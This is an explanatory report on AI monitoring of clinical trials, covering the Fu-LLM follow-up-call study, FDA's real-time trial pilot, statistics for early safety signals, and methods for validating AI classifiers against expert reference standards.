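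Three of the trial's 17 hospitals had kept recordings of their one-year calls, 1,191 in all. The team dropped 145 of them, including 84 that were too noisy, unclear or heavy in dialect to use. The remaining 1,046 calls were about 1,022 participants and typically lasted two and a half minutes. Speech recognition software transcribed them.

For each call, the model had to answer five questions with "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". Three experienced follow-up workers listened to the recordings to produce the reference standard, and two of them judged each call. They disagreed on 8% of the answers and resolved those by discussing them with experts. Shi and colleagues call this a "silver" standard because it rests only on what people said on the phone.

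Their model, Fu-LLM, is a version of Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A thousand calls is not much to train on, so the team added about 19,000 artificial examples, mostly invented calls and some rewritten ones. They split the real calls into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every call. The original Qwen2-7B found 51% of hospital admissions. Training on the real calls raised this to 78%, and adding the artificial examples raised it to 89%.

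| Question | "Yes" answers in the reference standard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the participant die? | 22 | 100% | 92% |
| Did the participant go into hospital? | 208 | 89% | 79% |
| Did the participant have surgery? | 171 | 95% | 75% |
| Did the participant take medication? | 827 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Did the participant answer in person? | 622 | 98% | 97% |
| All five | 1,850 | 97.5% | 93% |

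The overall recall of 97.5% overstates how well the AI detects harm, because more than three quarters of the "yes" answers concern medication or who was on the phone, which are both easy to get right. For deaths, admissions and surgery alone, recall is 92% (370 of 401). The recall and precision figures also cover only the answers that the experts marked "yes" or "no". For admissions, the experts marked about a quarter of the calls "uncertain" or "not mentioned".

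Fu-LLM found all 22 deaths, which is encouraging, but 22 is a small number. A model that misses one death in eight would still find all 22 about 5% of the time.

Shi and colleagues gave the same transcripts to several general models and to an older kind of classifier that uses word weights. In the next table, agreement is the share of all answers that matched the experts', including answers of "uncertain" and "not mentioned".

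| Model | Agreement | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu-LLM | 94% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 91.5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5% | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Word-weight classifier | 81% | 83.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2-7B without extra training | 72.5% | 82% | 70% |

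The best general models came close to Fu-LLM on plain yes-or-no cases, so most of the gap in agreement must involve "uncertain" and "not mentioned", where the right answer depends on the experts' conventions. Fu-LLM had been given hundreds of examples of those conventions, while the general models had only a prompt. These general models are at least about two years old. A sponsor choosing today might do just as well with a current general model and a careful prompt, but this would need to be tested.

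Another drawback of general models is that their performance can change when the provider updates them. On calls from one hospital, GPT-4's specificity was 91% in September 2023, 81% in January 2024 and 97.5% in April 2025.

Fu-LLM also outperformed four radiology trainees, who had experience of only about 30 follow-up calls, at judging 370 calls from a hospital in another province. Its recall was 97.5%, compared with the trainees' 85.5%, and its specificity was 93%, compared with 87%. The workers who set the reference standard had each made more than 300 calls. Fu-LLM had probably also trained on other calls from the same hospital, whereas Shi and colleagues chose that hospital because the trainees didn't know its calls. Shi and colleagues point out that many large trials rely on inexperienced staff, so the comparison is still relevant.

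Fu-LLM made some mistakes that a human listener would rarely make. A Chinese word that sounds like "dead" led it to report a death, although the rest of the conversation showed otherwise. It counted operations from before the trial as new ones. It also had trouble detecting hospital admissions, partly because participants described hospital visits as "health examinations". Staff who heard about an operation also tended to assume a hospital stay without asking about it, and the model did not make that inference.

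Overall agreement between the model and the experts was almost the same in the trial's two groups, at 93% and 94%. This matters because a monitor that misses more events in one group can create a false difference between treatments or hide a real one. But agreement on medication answers did vary between the groups.

### What the calls left out

The most instructive result comes from a comparison with medical records. An independent committee had used these records to identify participants who had died or had undergone invasive coronary angiography, a test in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Participants might not know that term, so the callers asked about "surgery".

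Fu-LLM agreed with the committee on almost every death. But it found only 65% of the angiographies, whereas its recall for surgery was 95% when measured against the phone-based labels. Human experts did no better, finding 64% of the angiographies. About a third of the angiographies were not clearly reported in the calls, so a better model could hardly have found them. A sponsor who saw only the 95% figure would badly overestimate how much could be detected from the follow-up calls.

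Shi and colleagues suggest that people check only Fu-LLM's "yes" answers and accept its "no" answers unread. At the hospital where the trainees were tested, this would have cut the number of answers to check by 57%, from 1,483 to 635, and missed about 15 of 588 true "yes" answers. These again include answers about medication and who was on the phone. The calculation also leaves out about 340 "uncertain" and "not mentioned" answers. If somebody has to follow those up too, the reduction is closer to 46%.

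Under this arrangement, a person reviews reported events and nobody oversees the rest. That may be acceptable for medication use, but Shi and colleagues say Fu-LLM needs human oversight for deaths and other critical outcomes. They didn't test how well staff would perform with its help.

### Why small trials give unclear answers

Even with perfect extraction and coding, a sponsor has to decide how many cases are too many. Suppose an early trial gives a new cancer drug to 20 people. Judging by earlier trials, 5% of such patients, or one person in this trial, would develop serious lung inflammation without the drug. If the drug triples that risk to 15%, three people would develop it on average.

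| Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm if the drug is harmless | Chance of catching the tripled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 26% | 82% |
| 3 cases | 8% | 60% |
| 4 cases | 2% | 35% |

None of these limits is good. A limit of two cases would stop trials of many harmless drugs. The usual statistical standard, a less than 5% chance of a false alarm, requires a limit of four, which would miss the tripled risk about two times in three. In a trial with 200 participants, a limit of 16 cases would give a false alarm 4% of the time and catch the tripled risk more than 99% of the time.

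Missed events make this worse. If the AI monitor loses 27 of every 100 cases along the chain, as in the earlier example, the chance of reaching four cases falls from 35% to 17%. An absence of cases also proves little, because a reaction that affects one person in ten has a 12% chance of affecting none of 20 participants.

Checking more often also increases the chance of a false alarm. With a single test after all 20 participants, the four-case limit gives a false alarm 1.6% of the time. If a computer repeats the test after every participant and raises the alarm whenever the result has a probability below 5%, the chance of a false alarm at some point rises to 7%. Statisticians can correct for repeated looks, but the correction makes real harm harder to detect. SURPASS, a research programme of the US health agency ARPA-H, aims in part to develop analysis that stays valid however often someone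 looks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026).

A placebo group helps, but not much when there are few cases. Ruth's trial had three cases of lung inflammation. If the tablet is harmless and the groups are equal in size, there is a one in eight chance that all three cases occur in the tablet group.

Clinical Leader's *Phase-Appropriate Signal Detection In Clinical Trials*, a summary of a white paper by the contract research organisation IQVIA, warns against overreading sparse early data and says statistics should inform medical experts' decisions. IQVIA sells safety services, but the advice makes sense when there are few cases to count. In a trial of 20 people, a doctor may learn more from the details of one case, such as whether the inflammation cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, than from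 the number of cases.

### FDA's real-time trials

On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced two cancer trials that would report results to the agency as they occur. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a Phase 1b trial, an earlier stage, in people with small cell lung cancer that hasn't spread widely. TRAVERSE's sites include MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen was still choosing its sites when the trials were announced.

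Normally, site staff copy data from medical records into a trial database, and the sponsor collects and analyses it before submitting it to FDA. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said that key information could take years to reach the agency. Existing rules already require faster reporting of suspected unexpected serious reactions, so the change would matter most for milder or expected events and for signs that a drug works.

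Both trials use a platform from Paradigm Health. Paradigm Health (2026) says the platform takes data directly from electronic health records and other sources, including free text, uses an algorithm to check the data against FDA-defined criteria, and sends only the relevant results to the sponsor and FDA. FDA and the sponsor agreed on the criteria for each trial beforehand. "Real time" here means days, whereas the older process takes months. *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told Reuters the agency isn't asking for raw patient records.

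FDA and Paradigm call these results "signals", which can cause confusion. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Makary's examples of a participant who develops a fever or goes into hospital, and a tumour that shrinks. A fever in one participant is an adverse event, not yet a safety signal. As the company describes it, Paradigm's platform covers the start of the detection process.

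Even supporters describe the data differently. In favourable comments collected by HHS, FDA's parent department, Paradigm's chief executive Kent Thoelke says that the company identifies signals in an individual patient's record, while the chair of the drug company Biocon praises FDA for receiving only aggregated figures, such as adverse event rates. An FDA reviewer could follow up a single worrying case with patient-level data but not with aggregated figures.

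### What the AI adds to the data feed

A large part of the speed comes from the data feed, which directly connects the hospital's records, the sponsor and FDA, though headlines gave AI much of the credit. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania explains in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (Schell) that data can go out as soon as staff enter them in the source record. This removes the copying and repackaging without requiring any AI.

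AI is useful where the information is in free text, such as a radiologist's report that a tumour has shrunk or a nurse's note about a new cough, because the software has to interpret language. A simple rule is enough to detect a temperature above 38°C or check an admission date. Paradigm says its platform handles unstructured sources and evaluates the criteria "algorithmically", but its public description doesn't specify which criteria use a language model and which use rules.

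The platform and the classifier can fail separately. If Ruth had been in such a trial, the platform could have detected her admission on 19 March, four days before her husband rang. But this would have required the hospital in the other town to be connected to the platform, and even then the classifier could have missed the event in the discharge letter.

The FDA says it has "received and validated" signals from TRAVERSE and that this establishes the technical feasibility of sharing them. This is good evidence that the connection works, but it doesn't show how many adverse events the platform missed. To find out, people would have to search the same participants' records independently and compare the adverse events they find with those the platform found.

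### Measuring whether it works

FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), published on 29 April, asks the public how to design and judge a larger pilot. In several questions about monitoring, FDA asks which metrics to use for the time taken to detect and respond to safety signals, how to assess AI's effect on adverse event rates and protocol deviations, and how to detect a decline in a model's performance. It also asks what to compare the AI-supported trials with, and suggests past trials, current trials without AI, or simulations.

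Records alone may not show whether an AI monitor reduces adverse events and deviations, because a better monitor can also lead staff to record a larger share of them. Suppose 100 deviations happen in an ordinary trial and staff record 60 of them. In a similar trial with an AI monitor, staff correct problems earlier, so only 90 happen, but they record 80. The trial with the AI monitor had fewer deviations but recorded a third more, so comparing the records would make the monitor look harmful. To compare how many deviations actually happened, FDA would need an independent search for them in at least a sample of records from both trials.

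Average detection time includes only the events that the software finds, so a system that detects half of all serious events within a day could look better than one that detects nearly all of them within three days. The FDA should therefore ask for recall (the share of serious events that the software detects) as well as detection time.

Comparisons with past trials would also fail to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the data feed. A trial with the feed but no language model would separate them. It seems a better comparator than any of FDA's three suggestions, though a sponsor might be reluctant to pay for it.

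### Hopes and worries

Supporters mostly talk about saving time. Makary said that 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks, and Walsh saw an opportunity to cut 20–40% of overall trial time, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). The two trials haven't yet confirmed these hopes. Staff could also benefit. MD Anderson's Jennifer Litton, quoted by HHS, complains that staff collect vast amounts of data by hand and enter them in several systems that can't communicate, which takes time away from patients. Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, told Schell that the company wants to learn whether a trial closer to routine care can reduce this burden and remain rigorous.

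The best safety argument for AI monitoring is that several people could see a problem early. If two participants at different hospitals develop the same complication in one week, the sponsor and the FDA might both know within days.

But they might also react too soon. Schell reports that critics worry about pressure to act on immature signals and about a blurred boundary between sponsors and regulators. The 20-person trial suggests that the first worry is justified, because two cases of lung inflammation would appear in about a quarter of such trials even if the drug were harmless. An FDA reviewer who sees the second case arrive may find it hard to wait. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) recommends basic validation of critical values and safety signals, and warns against changing the rules of analysis in response to emerging data. Validation would catch a misread note or a wrong date,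 but it wouldn't help with two real cases that happened by chance. Sponsors and FDA would need to agree in advance how to respond to a given number of cases.

In remarks to reporters quoted by Eglovitch, Walsh asked whether FDA could decide "based on less information". That may be reasonable when the extra data are irrelevant, but a reviewer who receives only the events that met a criterion can't check what the software left out and has less context for judging the events it sent.

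Sarah Moeller, a consultant on regulatory inspections, points out in Schell's article that fast transmission doesn't ensure that participants gave proper consent or that safety staff and the data monitoring committee have reviewed the data. The usual process is slow partly because people check things along the way.

Governance is the other main worry. Clinical Research News' *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape* (2026) reports advice that a sponsor is probably not ready if it can't quickly say who reviews a signal, what decisions are possible and how staff document them. If FDA and Amgen learn of a hospital admission at the same moment, for example, it should already be clear whether FDA will wait for the medical monitor's assessment and whether the data monitoring committee will also be told. Companies and academics who commented on the pilot also asked FDA for clearer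 objectives and a governance structure with specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

Sponsors nevertheless seem to like the idea. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* reports that Paradigm analysed all 20 comments filed by sponsors and found that every one supported the shift. Paradigm has an obvious interest in this result. It also found that sponsors expect less benefit in small, closely monitored trials that give a drug to people for the first time, which is more telling because it doesn't help Paradigm's case. FDA's proposed pilot is for early-phase trials, which include these. Doctors in such trials may already be watching every participant closely, and there are too few participants for statistics to add much.

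### Has FDA chosen the pilot's participants?

The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and finish choosing participants in August, but it apparently hadn't announced any choices by early November. It had extended the comment deadline from 29 May to 29 June, and Schell reported on 5 June that Makary and Walsh, the initiative's most visible supporters, had left the agency.

In a late August interview for *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access* (Caffrey, 2026), Thoelke still spoke of taking part in future rounds. He also said that the company had been running real-time trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen since December. If FDA was right in April that Amgen was still selecting sites, the work with Amgen must have been preparatory. On 3 November, Schell's *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* listed the two original trials and the request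 for information, but no selected participants. FDA may have chosen some without announcing it.

The FDA's Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot is easy to confuse with this programme, but it doesn't test AI monitoring. The pilot, which began accepting applications in September (FDA, 2026), pairs drug companies with research institutions to shorten the time before a drug's first trial in people.

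## How is an AI monitor validated?

A sponsor validates an AI monitor by running it on records that experts have labelled and checking whether it is accurate enough for its intended job. Important deviations and serious harms are rare, so the sponsor may need thousands of labelled records to get enough true cases. The experts also disagree about some of the labels.

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) contains the most detailed official procedure. It sets no minimum recall or precision, so each sponsor has to propose and defend its own minimums.

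### FDA's seven steps

The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A sponsor has to establish a model's credibility, which FDA defines as trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. For an AI monitor in Ruth's trial, the seven steps might look like this.

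1. Define the question, for example "Which site notes describe an important deviation?"
2. Define the context of use. The classifier reads every note overnight, a central monitor reads the flagged ones, and nobody reads the rest except for a monthly sample.
3. Assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
4. Write a plan that describes the model, the data behind it, the tests and the performance it must reach.
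5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

A model that fails at step 7 may still be usable. The sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards or change the modelling approach. Otherwise the sponsor has to revise or reject the context of use.

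FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the model risk and the plan with the agency before testing. It may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, and for full details of the design, training data and testing of a high-risk one. The sponsor should agree with FDA on whether to submit the final report or keep it for inspectors.

FDA doesn't appear to have finalised the guidance. The agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026. *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), an article that the software vendor IntuitionLabs updated on 16 October, also called it a draft. A final version wouldn't be binding either, since FDA guidance contains recommendations.

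Staff departures may have slowed the work. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas calls AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact person named in the draft, says it is unclear who now leads FDA-wide AI efforts. FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). That guidance could apply to AI monitors more directly, but the centre isn't obliged to issue all the guidance it plans.

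### Who goes home after dosing?

FDA explains model risk with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The data showed that some participants had a low risk, so the sponsor now wants a model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants the model rates as low-risk will go home.

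Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence used to answer the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, including how likely that harm is. Model risk is high here because both ratings are high. The model's output alone determines who goes home, and someone could have the reaction at home, far from treatment.

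In a second example, a camera system checks whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch before releasing it, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

A sponsor can lower the model's influence by adding a reviewer, but not the decision consequence, which doesn't depend on how the sponsor uses the model. If a doctor examined each Drug A participant and made the final decision, the model's influence would probably be rated lower, and FDA might accept less evidence about the model.

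This assumes that the review works. The staff who measure Drug B's vials would find an underfilled one in their sample even if the camera had failed completely. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary of a note has no independent evidence, and one who accepts almost every suggestion will correct few of the model's mistakes. When the context of use includes a human in the loop, FDA therefore asks sponsors to evaluate the human and the AI as a team. If a classifier flags 80% of important deviations and reviewers correctly confirm 90% of those, the team finds only 72% of the important deviations.

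Reviewing only the flags also leaves the unflagged records unchecked, and these made up 910 of the 1,000 in the invented counts for Ruth's trial. The classifier had as much influence over those records as the model had in the Drug A example. A sponsor who rates the influence as low because "a person reviews every flag" is considering only the flagged records, which are less than a tenth of the total.

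### Is sorting deviations an operational use?

The draft doesn't cover AI used for operational efficiency, such as in internal workflows or resource allocation, if it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A vendor might argue that sorting deviations is an internal workflow.

Excluding the classifier from the guidance is reasonable if staff read every deviation anyway and the classifier only changes the order. A wrong label then wastes some time. If staff read only the flagged deviations, the exclusion no longer applies, because a missed deviation can leave a participant at risk or distort the trial's main result. Whether the guidance covers a classifier could therefore depend on how each company uses it.

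Merck's comparison of sites is a harder case. It helps auditors decide where to look first, which sounds like allocating resources. The exclusion probably applies if the usual monitoring continues at the other sites, but probably not if the company cancels visits because a site's score looks normal.

The guidance also applies only to AI that supports regulatory decisions, but FDA defines these broadly to include a sponsor's own actions to comply with FDA rules, such as the rules for testing a new drug in people. The lawyers Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw (2025) point out in *10 practical takeaways from FDA's biopharma AI guidance* that the draft also covers activities whose records a sponsor keeps for inspectors. A classifier that helps decide whether a sponsor must report a suspected reaction would very likely be covered.

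FDA's list of examples includes processing adverse event reports for marketed drugs, but not monitoring a trial in progress. The agency encourages uncertain sponsors to ask. Its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program handles only marketed drugs, so a sponsor would do better to ask for a formal meeting about the drug in the trial.

### What EMA, CIOMS and ICH add

FDA and EMA released ten joint principles for AI in drug development on 14 January 2026, according to FDA (2026). FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them:

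- human-centric design
- a risk-based approach
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- multidisciplinary expertise
- data governance and documentation
- good practice in model design and development
- risk-based performance assessment
- life cycle management
- clear, essential information

They add little about validation to the 2025 draft, which covers context of use, risk-based testing and life cycle management in much more detail. They are useful mainly because the European regulator has also agreed to them.

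Law firms differ on whether companies must follow the principles. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) describes traceable, fit-for-use data as a mandatory prerequisite under the sixth and seventh principles, while Spontoni's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) calls adoption voluntary. Spontoni seems to be right, because FDA says developers "can consider" the principles. But Crowell & Moring also point out that existing rules require accurate, complete and traceable data in regulatory submissions.

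The same firm says that ICH M15, a guideline on model-informed drug development adopted in January 2026, expressly covers AI models and sets expectations for validating them. M15 mainly concerns models that inform decisions about the drug itself, such as the choice of dose, so it is unclear how much of it would apply to a program that sorts site notes.

*CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025) summarised the draft CIOMS report for EMA. According to this summary, organisations should show acceptable results under realistic conditions, include enough of each relevant type of data, and pay special attention to rare events such as safety signals. They should keep checking for declining performance after launch. Safety staff also need to learn to appraise AI systems critically, including those their company buys. The final CIOMS report has a separate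 section on assessing systems with a human in the loop and a table of what to disclose about performance.

### Building a reference standard

All of this testing depends on the reference standard. A careful sponsor might build one as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of records from trials similar to the one where the AI monitor will work, without regard to whether the classifier flags them.
2. Write labelling rules with examples, such as whether a scan two weeks late is an important deviation.
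3. Have at least two experts label every record separately, without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. Record how often they disagree, and then settle the disagreements.
5. Lock the labels before running the classifier.

A common shortcut is to label only the flagged records. This measures precision but not recall, because nobody has checked the unflagged records for problems the monitor missed.

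FDA wants the test data to be independent of the development data, and gives the example of data from a different trial or health care system. Splitting one trial's records at random is a weaker test, because the same coordinator's phrases will appear in both sets.

Development data also include the records used to choose between versions of a model, which FDA calls tuning data. Roche compared 27 combinations of prompts and settings on the same 309 deviation records and chose the best one. Those records are therefore tuning data, and the 85% recall measured on them is probably slightly too high. The sponsor would need new records to test the chosen combination.

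The draft also asks where a pre-trained model's original training data came from. Sponsors who use a commercial language model often can't answer in any detail. This matters less when testing on a confidential deviation log than on public data, which may have been in the model's training data.

### When the experts disagree

The share of records on which two experts agree can overstate how well they agree. Suppose each expert calls 10% of the records important. If they chose at random, they would agree on 82%, mostly because both would usually say "unimportant". Suppose they actually agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts agree on only a third of the records that at least one of them called important.

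Settling the disagreements produces one label per record, but some of those labels will still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records contain important deviations, and the final labels are wrong for a random 5% of those records and 5% of the rest. Five important deviations would be labeled "unimportant", and 45 other records would be labeled "important". The reference standard would then contain 140 records labeled "important".

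A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 100 true cases, but only 95 of those are labeled positive, so its measured precision would be 95%. The labels mark 140 cases as positive in total, so its measured recall would be 95 of 140, or 68%. A sponsor who required 90% recall would reject this classifier even though it made no mistakes.

Labeling errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the experts and the classifier both misread the same ambiguous abbreviation, their shared mistake counts as a success. The phone-based labels in the Chinese heart trial had a similar effect, because they left out procedures that nobody had clearly mentioned.

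FDA asks sponsors to describe how they created the reference labels and how well that method performs. For expert labels, this should include how often the experts disagreed with each other and, ideally, with themselves. Roche's two reviewers initially disagreed on 20% of records. A difference of two or three points between classifiers means very little when they are tested against labels like those.

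### One language model grading another

Because expert labels are expensive, a second language model can do the grading instead. At Merck, GPT-5.2 accepted 887 of 1,000 assigned topics. Converting this acceptance rate into accuracy requires knowing how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

Accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted). The rates in the first two columns below are invented because Merck's study doesn't provide them.

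| Right topics the grader accepts | Wrong topics the grader accepts | True accuracy if it accepts 88.7% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 81% |
| 95% | 20% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 98% |

The grader may be lenient because it sees the proposed topic before judging it, and a plausible wrong topic is easier to accept than to come up with independently. Models trained on similar text may also misunderstand the same medical shorthand.

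To measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers, experts have to label a sample that includes plenty of them, without seeing either model's answer. The grader can then be useful for cheap, frequent checks, as long as nobody changes it. Even with a good grader, a random sample of 1,000 records will include only about ten from a category that makes up 1% of deviations, which is too few to judge how well the system handles that category.

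### Precision depends on how common true cases are

A third of the records in Roche's test were true cases, partly because of the keyword search. Based on the percentages for the chosen prompt, the model correctly flagged about 88 records, wrongly flagged about 90 and missed 15 or 16 true cases. It left roughly 115 of the 205 unrelated records unflagged, a specificity of about 56%.

If recall and specificity stay the same, precision falls quickly as true cases become rarer. The next table shows an example with 1,000 records.

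| Share of true cases | True cases | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Roche's test set) | 337 | 285 | 291 | 49% |
| 10% | 100 | 85 | 395 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 42 | 417 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 435 | 2% |

At 10%, the reviewers would read 480 records to find 85 true cases. At 1%, they would read more than 50 flags for each true case, and some reviewers would presumably stop paying attention.

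The real decline might be smaller, because specificity might be higher than 56% in an ordinary log. Records that mention progression are probably the ones the model is most likely to flag wrongly, and an ordinary log contains fewer of them. The sponsor can check this by testing the model on a random sample of the log where it plans to use it. A sponsor who wants more true cases can add records selected by keyword, but should measure the model's performance on them separately and then weight the results to match the real log.

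### How many true cases does a test need?

The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The 95% interval for the recall of Roche's model runs from about 76% to 90%, so the model might miss between about 10% and 24% of true cases.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a sponsor needs at least 59 true cases, and 59 is enough only if the classifier finds them all. A classifier with exactly 95% recall would find all of 59 true cases 4.8% of the time, but all of 58 true cases 5.1% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. If 1% of records are true cases, experts have to label about 5,900 records to find 59. At the pace of Roche's reviewers, that would take nearly 30 working days.

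Even a classifier with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 and passing this test. A larger test that allows a miss or two is fairer, but it takes more labelling.

| Misses allowed | True cases needed | Records to label if 1% are true cases | Chance that a classifier with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 87% |

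The sponsor has to choose a row before the test, because adding records after a failure until the classifier passes would make the 95% confidence meaningless.

A passing validation result is weaker evidence if several of the true cases come from one site, because a classifier that misreads one coordinator's shorthand will probably misread it every time.

It takes less work to collect true cases that staff found in past trials. A sponsor could easily gather 124 of these without labelling thousands of records. But because staff noticed these cases, they are probably easier to detect than average. A classifier might find all of them and still miss most of the deviations that people tend to overlook. The sponsor could add invented difficult cases to help find particular weaknesses, but results on those cases are weak evidence of recall in a real trial.

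### Checking the records nobody reads

Once an AI monitor is running, reviewers learn its precision from their daily work because they read every flag. To estimate recall, they also have to read some unflagged records. Suppose reviewers read a random 300 of 10,000 unflagged records and find no true cases.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of the unflagged records were true cases, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. The sponsor can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but 1% of 10,000 is still 100 missed cases. (A useful shortcut is to divide three by the sample size.)

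Whether 100 misses would matter depends on how many true cases the monitor has flagged. If it has flagged 400 important deviations, recall could be as low as 80%. If the target is rarer and the monitor has flagged only 50 true cases, recall could be as low as 33%. To show fewer than ten misses among the 10,000 records, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 of them and find no misses.

Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In the invented example from Ruth's trial, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added 160 flags and found eight of the ten missed deviations. If reviewers read a random 100 of those 160 records and find five deviations, they can estimate that the group contains eight. They still need to sample the lowest-scoring records, because a classifier can give a very low score to a record that contains a deviation.

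If a language model returns only a category, reviewers have no score to guide their sampling. They could use other clues to choose what to sample, such as mentions of hospitals in the notes or a low number of past flags at a site.

### Sites, languages and patient groups

A classifier can perform well overall but badly on a smaller group. Suppose a test includes 900 true cases in English and 100 in Polish, and the classifier finds 95% of the English cases but only 60% of the Polish ones. Overall recall is 91.5%, but the Polish participants get much less protection than that figure suggests.

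Durand says that organisations should check that test data adequately represent the relevant groups, and evaluate performance in each group when possible. "When possible" is important because few sponsors will label enough records to do this for one trial. To get the 59-case result separately for each of eight languages, a sponsor would need 472 true cases, or about 47,200 labelled records if 1% are true cases.

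A sponsor can instead choose the most important comparisons, such as between languages for free text. Older participants may deserve a separate check because a classifier may misclassify a new symptom as part of an existing illness. The classifier's recall should also be similar in the treatment and placebo groups, but only someone outside the trial team can check this.

Testing each site separately is usually impractical because a site may have few true cases. If it has five, a single miss lowers recall to 80%, and that miss might be bad luck. Sponsors can instead group sites by country, record system or type of hospital, or train the classifier on some sites and test it on the others. The second method is a better test of how the classifier will perform when a new hospital joins the trial.

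### Running the monitor silently

A sponsor can run an AI monitor silently in a live trial to test how it handles records that arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong order, which tests on past records can't show. The monitor records timestamped flags, but trial staff don't see them and continue their usual monitoring. Afterwards, experts compare what each method found and when.

A 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI also includes this "shadow deployment" among possible forms of evidence, ranging from tests on past patient data to prospective clinical studies (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA paper doesn't cover trial monitoring, but the same method would work there.

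Experts need to judge every deviation that only the AI monitor or only the existing monitoring found, because the existing monitoring can miss deviations and shouldn't be treated as the reference standard. Suppose the existing monitoring finds 60 true deviations and the silent AI monitor finds 80, with 48 found by both. If the sponsor counts only the existing monitoring's findings as true, it will count 32 of the AI monitor's correct findings as false flags.

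The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many deviations both methods missed. The AI monitor found 48 of the 60 deviations that people found, or 80%. If it found 80% of all deviations, the total is about 100. Together the two methods found 92, so both missed about eight. The true number missed is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the two methods miss deviations independently, and in practice both tend to find the obvious cases.

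Silent running creates an ethical problem if the AI monitor flags a serious event that nobody has reported. The sponsor can't leave a participant in danger to avoid affecting the comparison. One solution is to have a doctor outside the trial team read the most serious flags every day, pass on any genuine emergency, and record whether and when the usual monitoring would have caught it.

A silent test should be followed by a test with real reviewers, because a silent test can't show how staff will respond to the flags. Reviewers may ignore true flags or spend so long on false ones that they neglect other work.

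### Retesting after a change

A validation result applies to one version of an AI monitor in one setting. FDA wants sponsors to check the monitor's performance over time, as often as the risk warrants, and to set triggers for retesting. If a change affects performance, sponsors may need to repeat some of the steps in their plan. FDA wrote this part of the draft mainly with drug manufacturing in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a trial that lasts several years.

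For an AI monitor, sensible triggers would include:

- a new version of the model, including one that the provider installs
- a new prompt or threshold
- an amendment to the protocol
- a new country, language or hospital record system
- a change to the database forms or the medical dictionary

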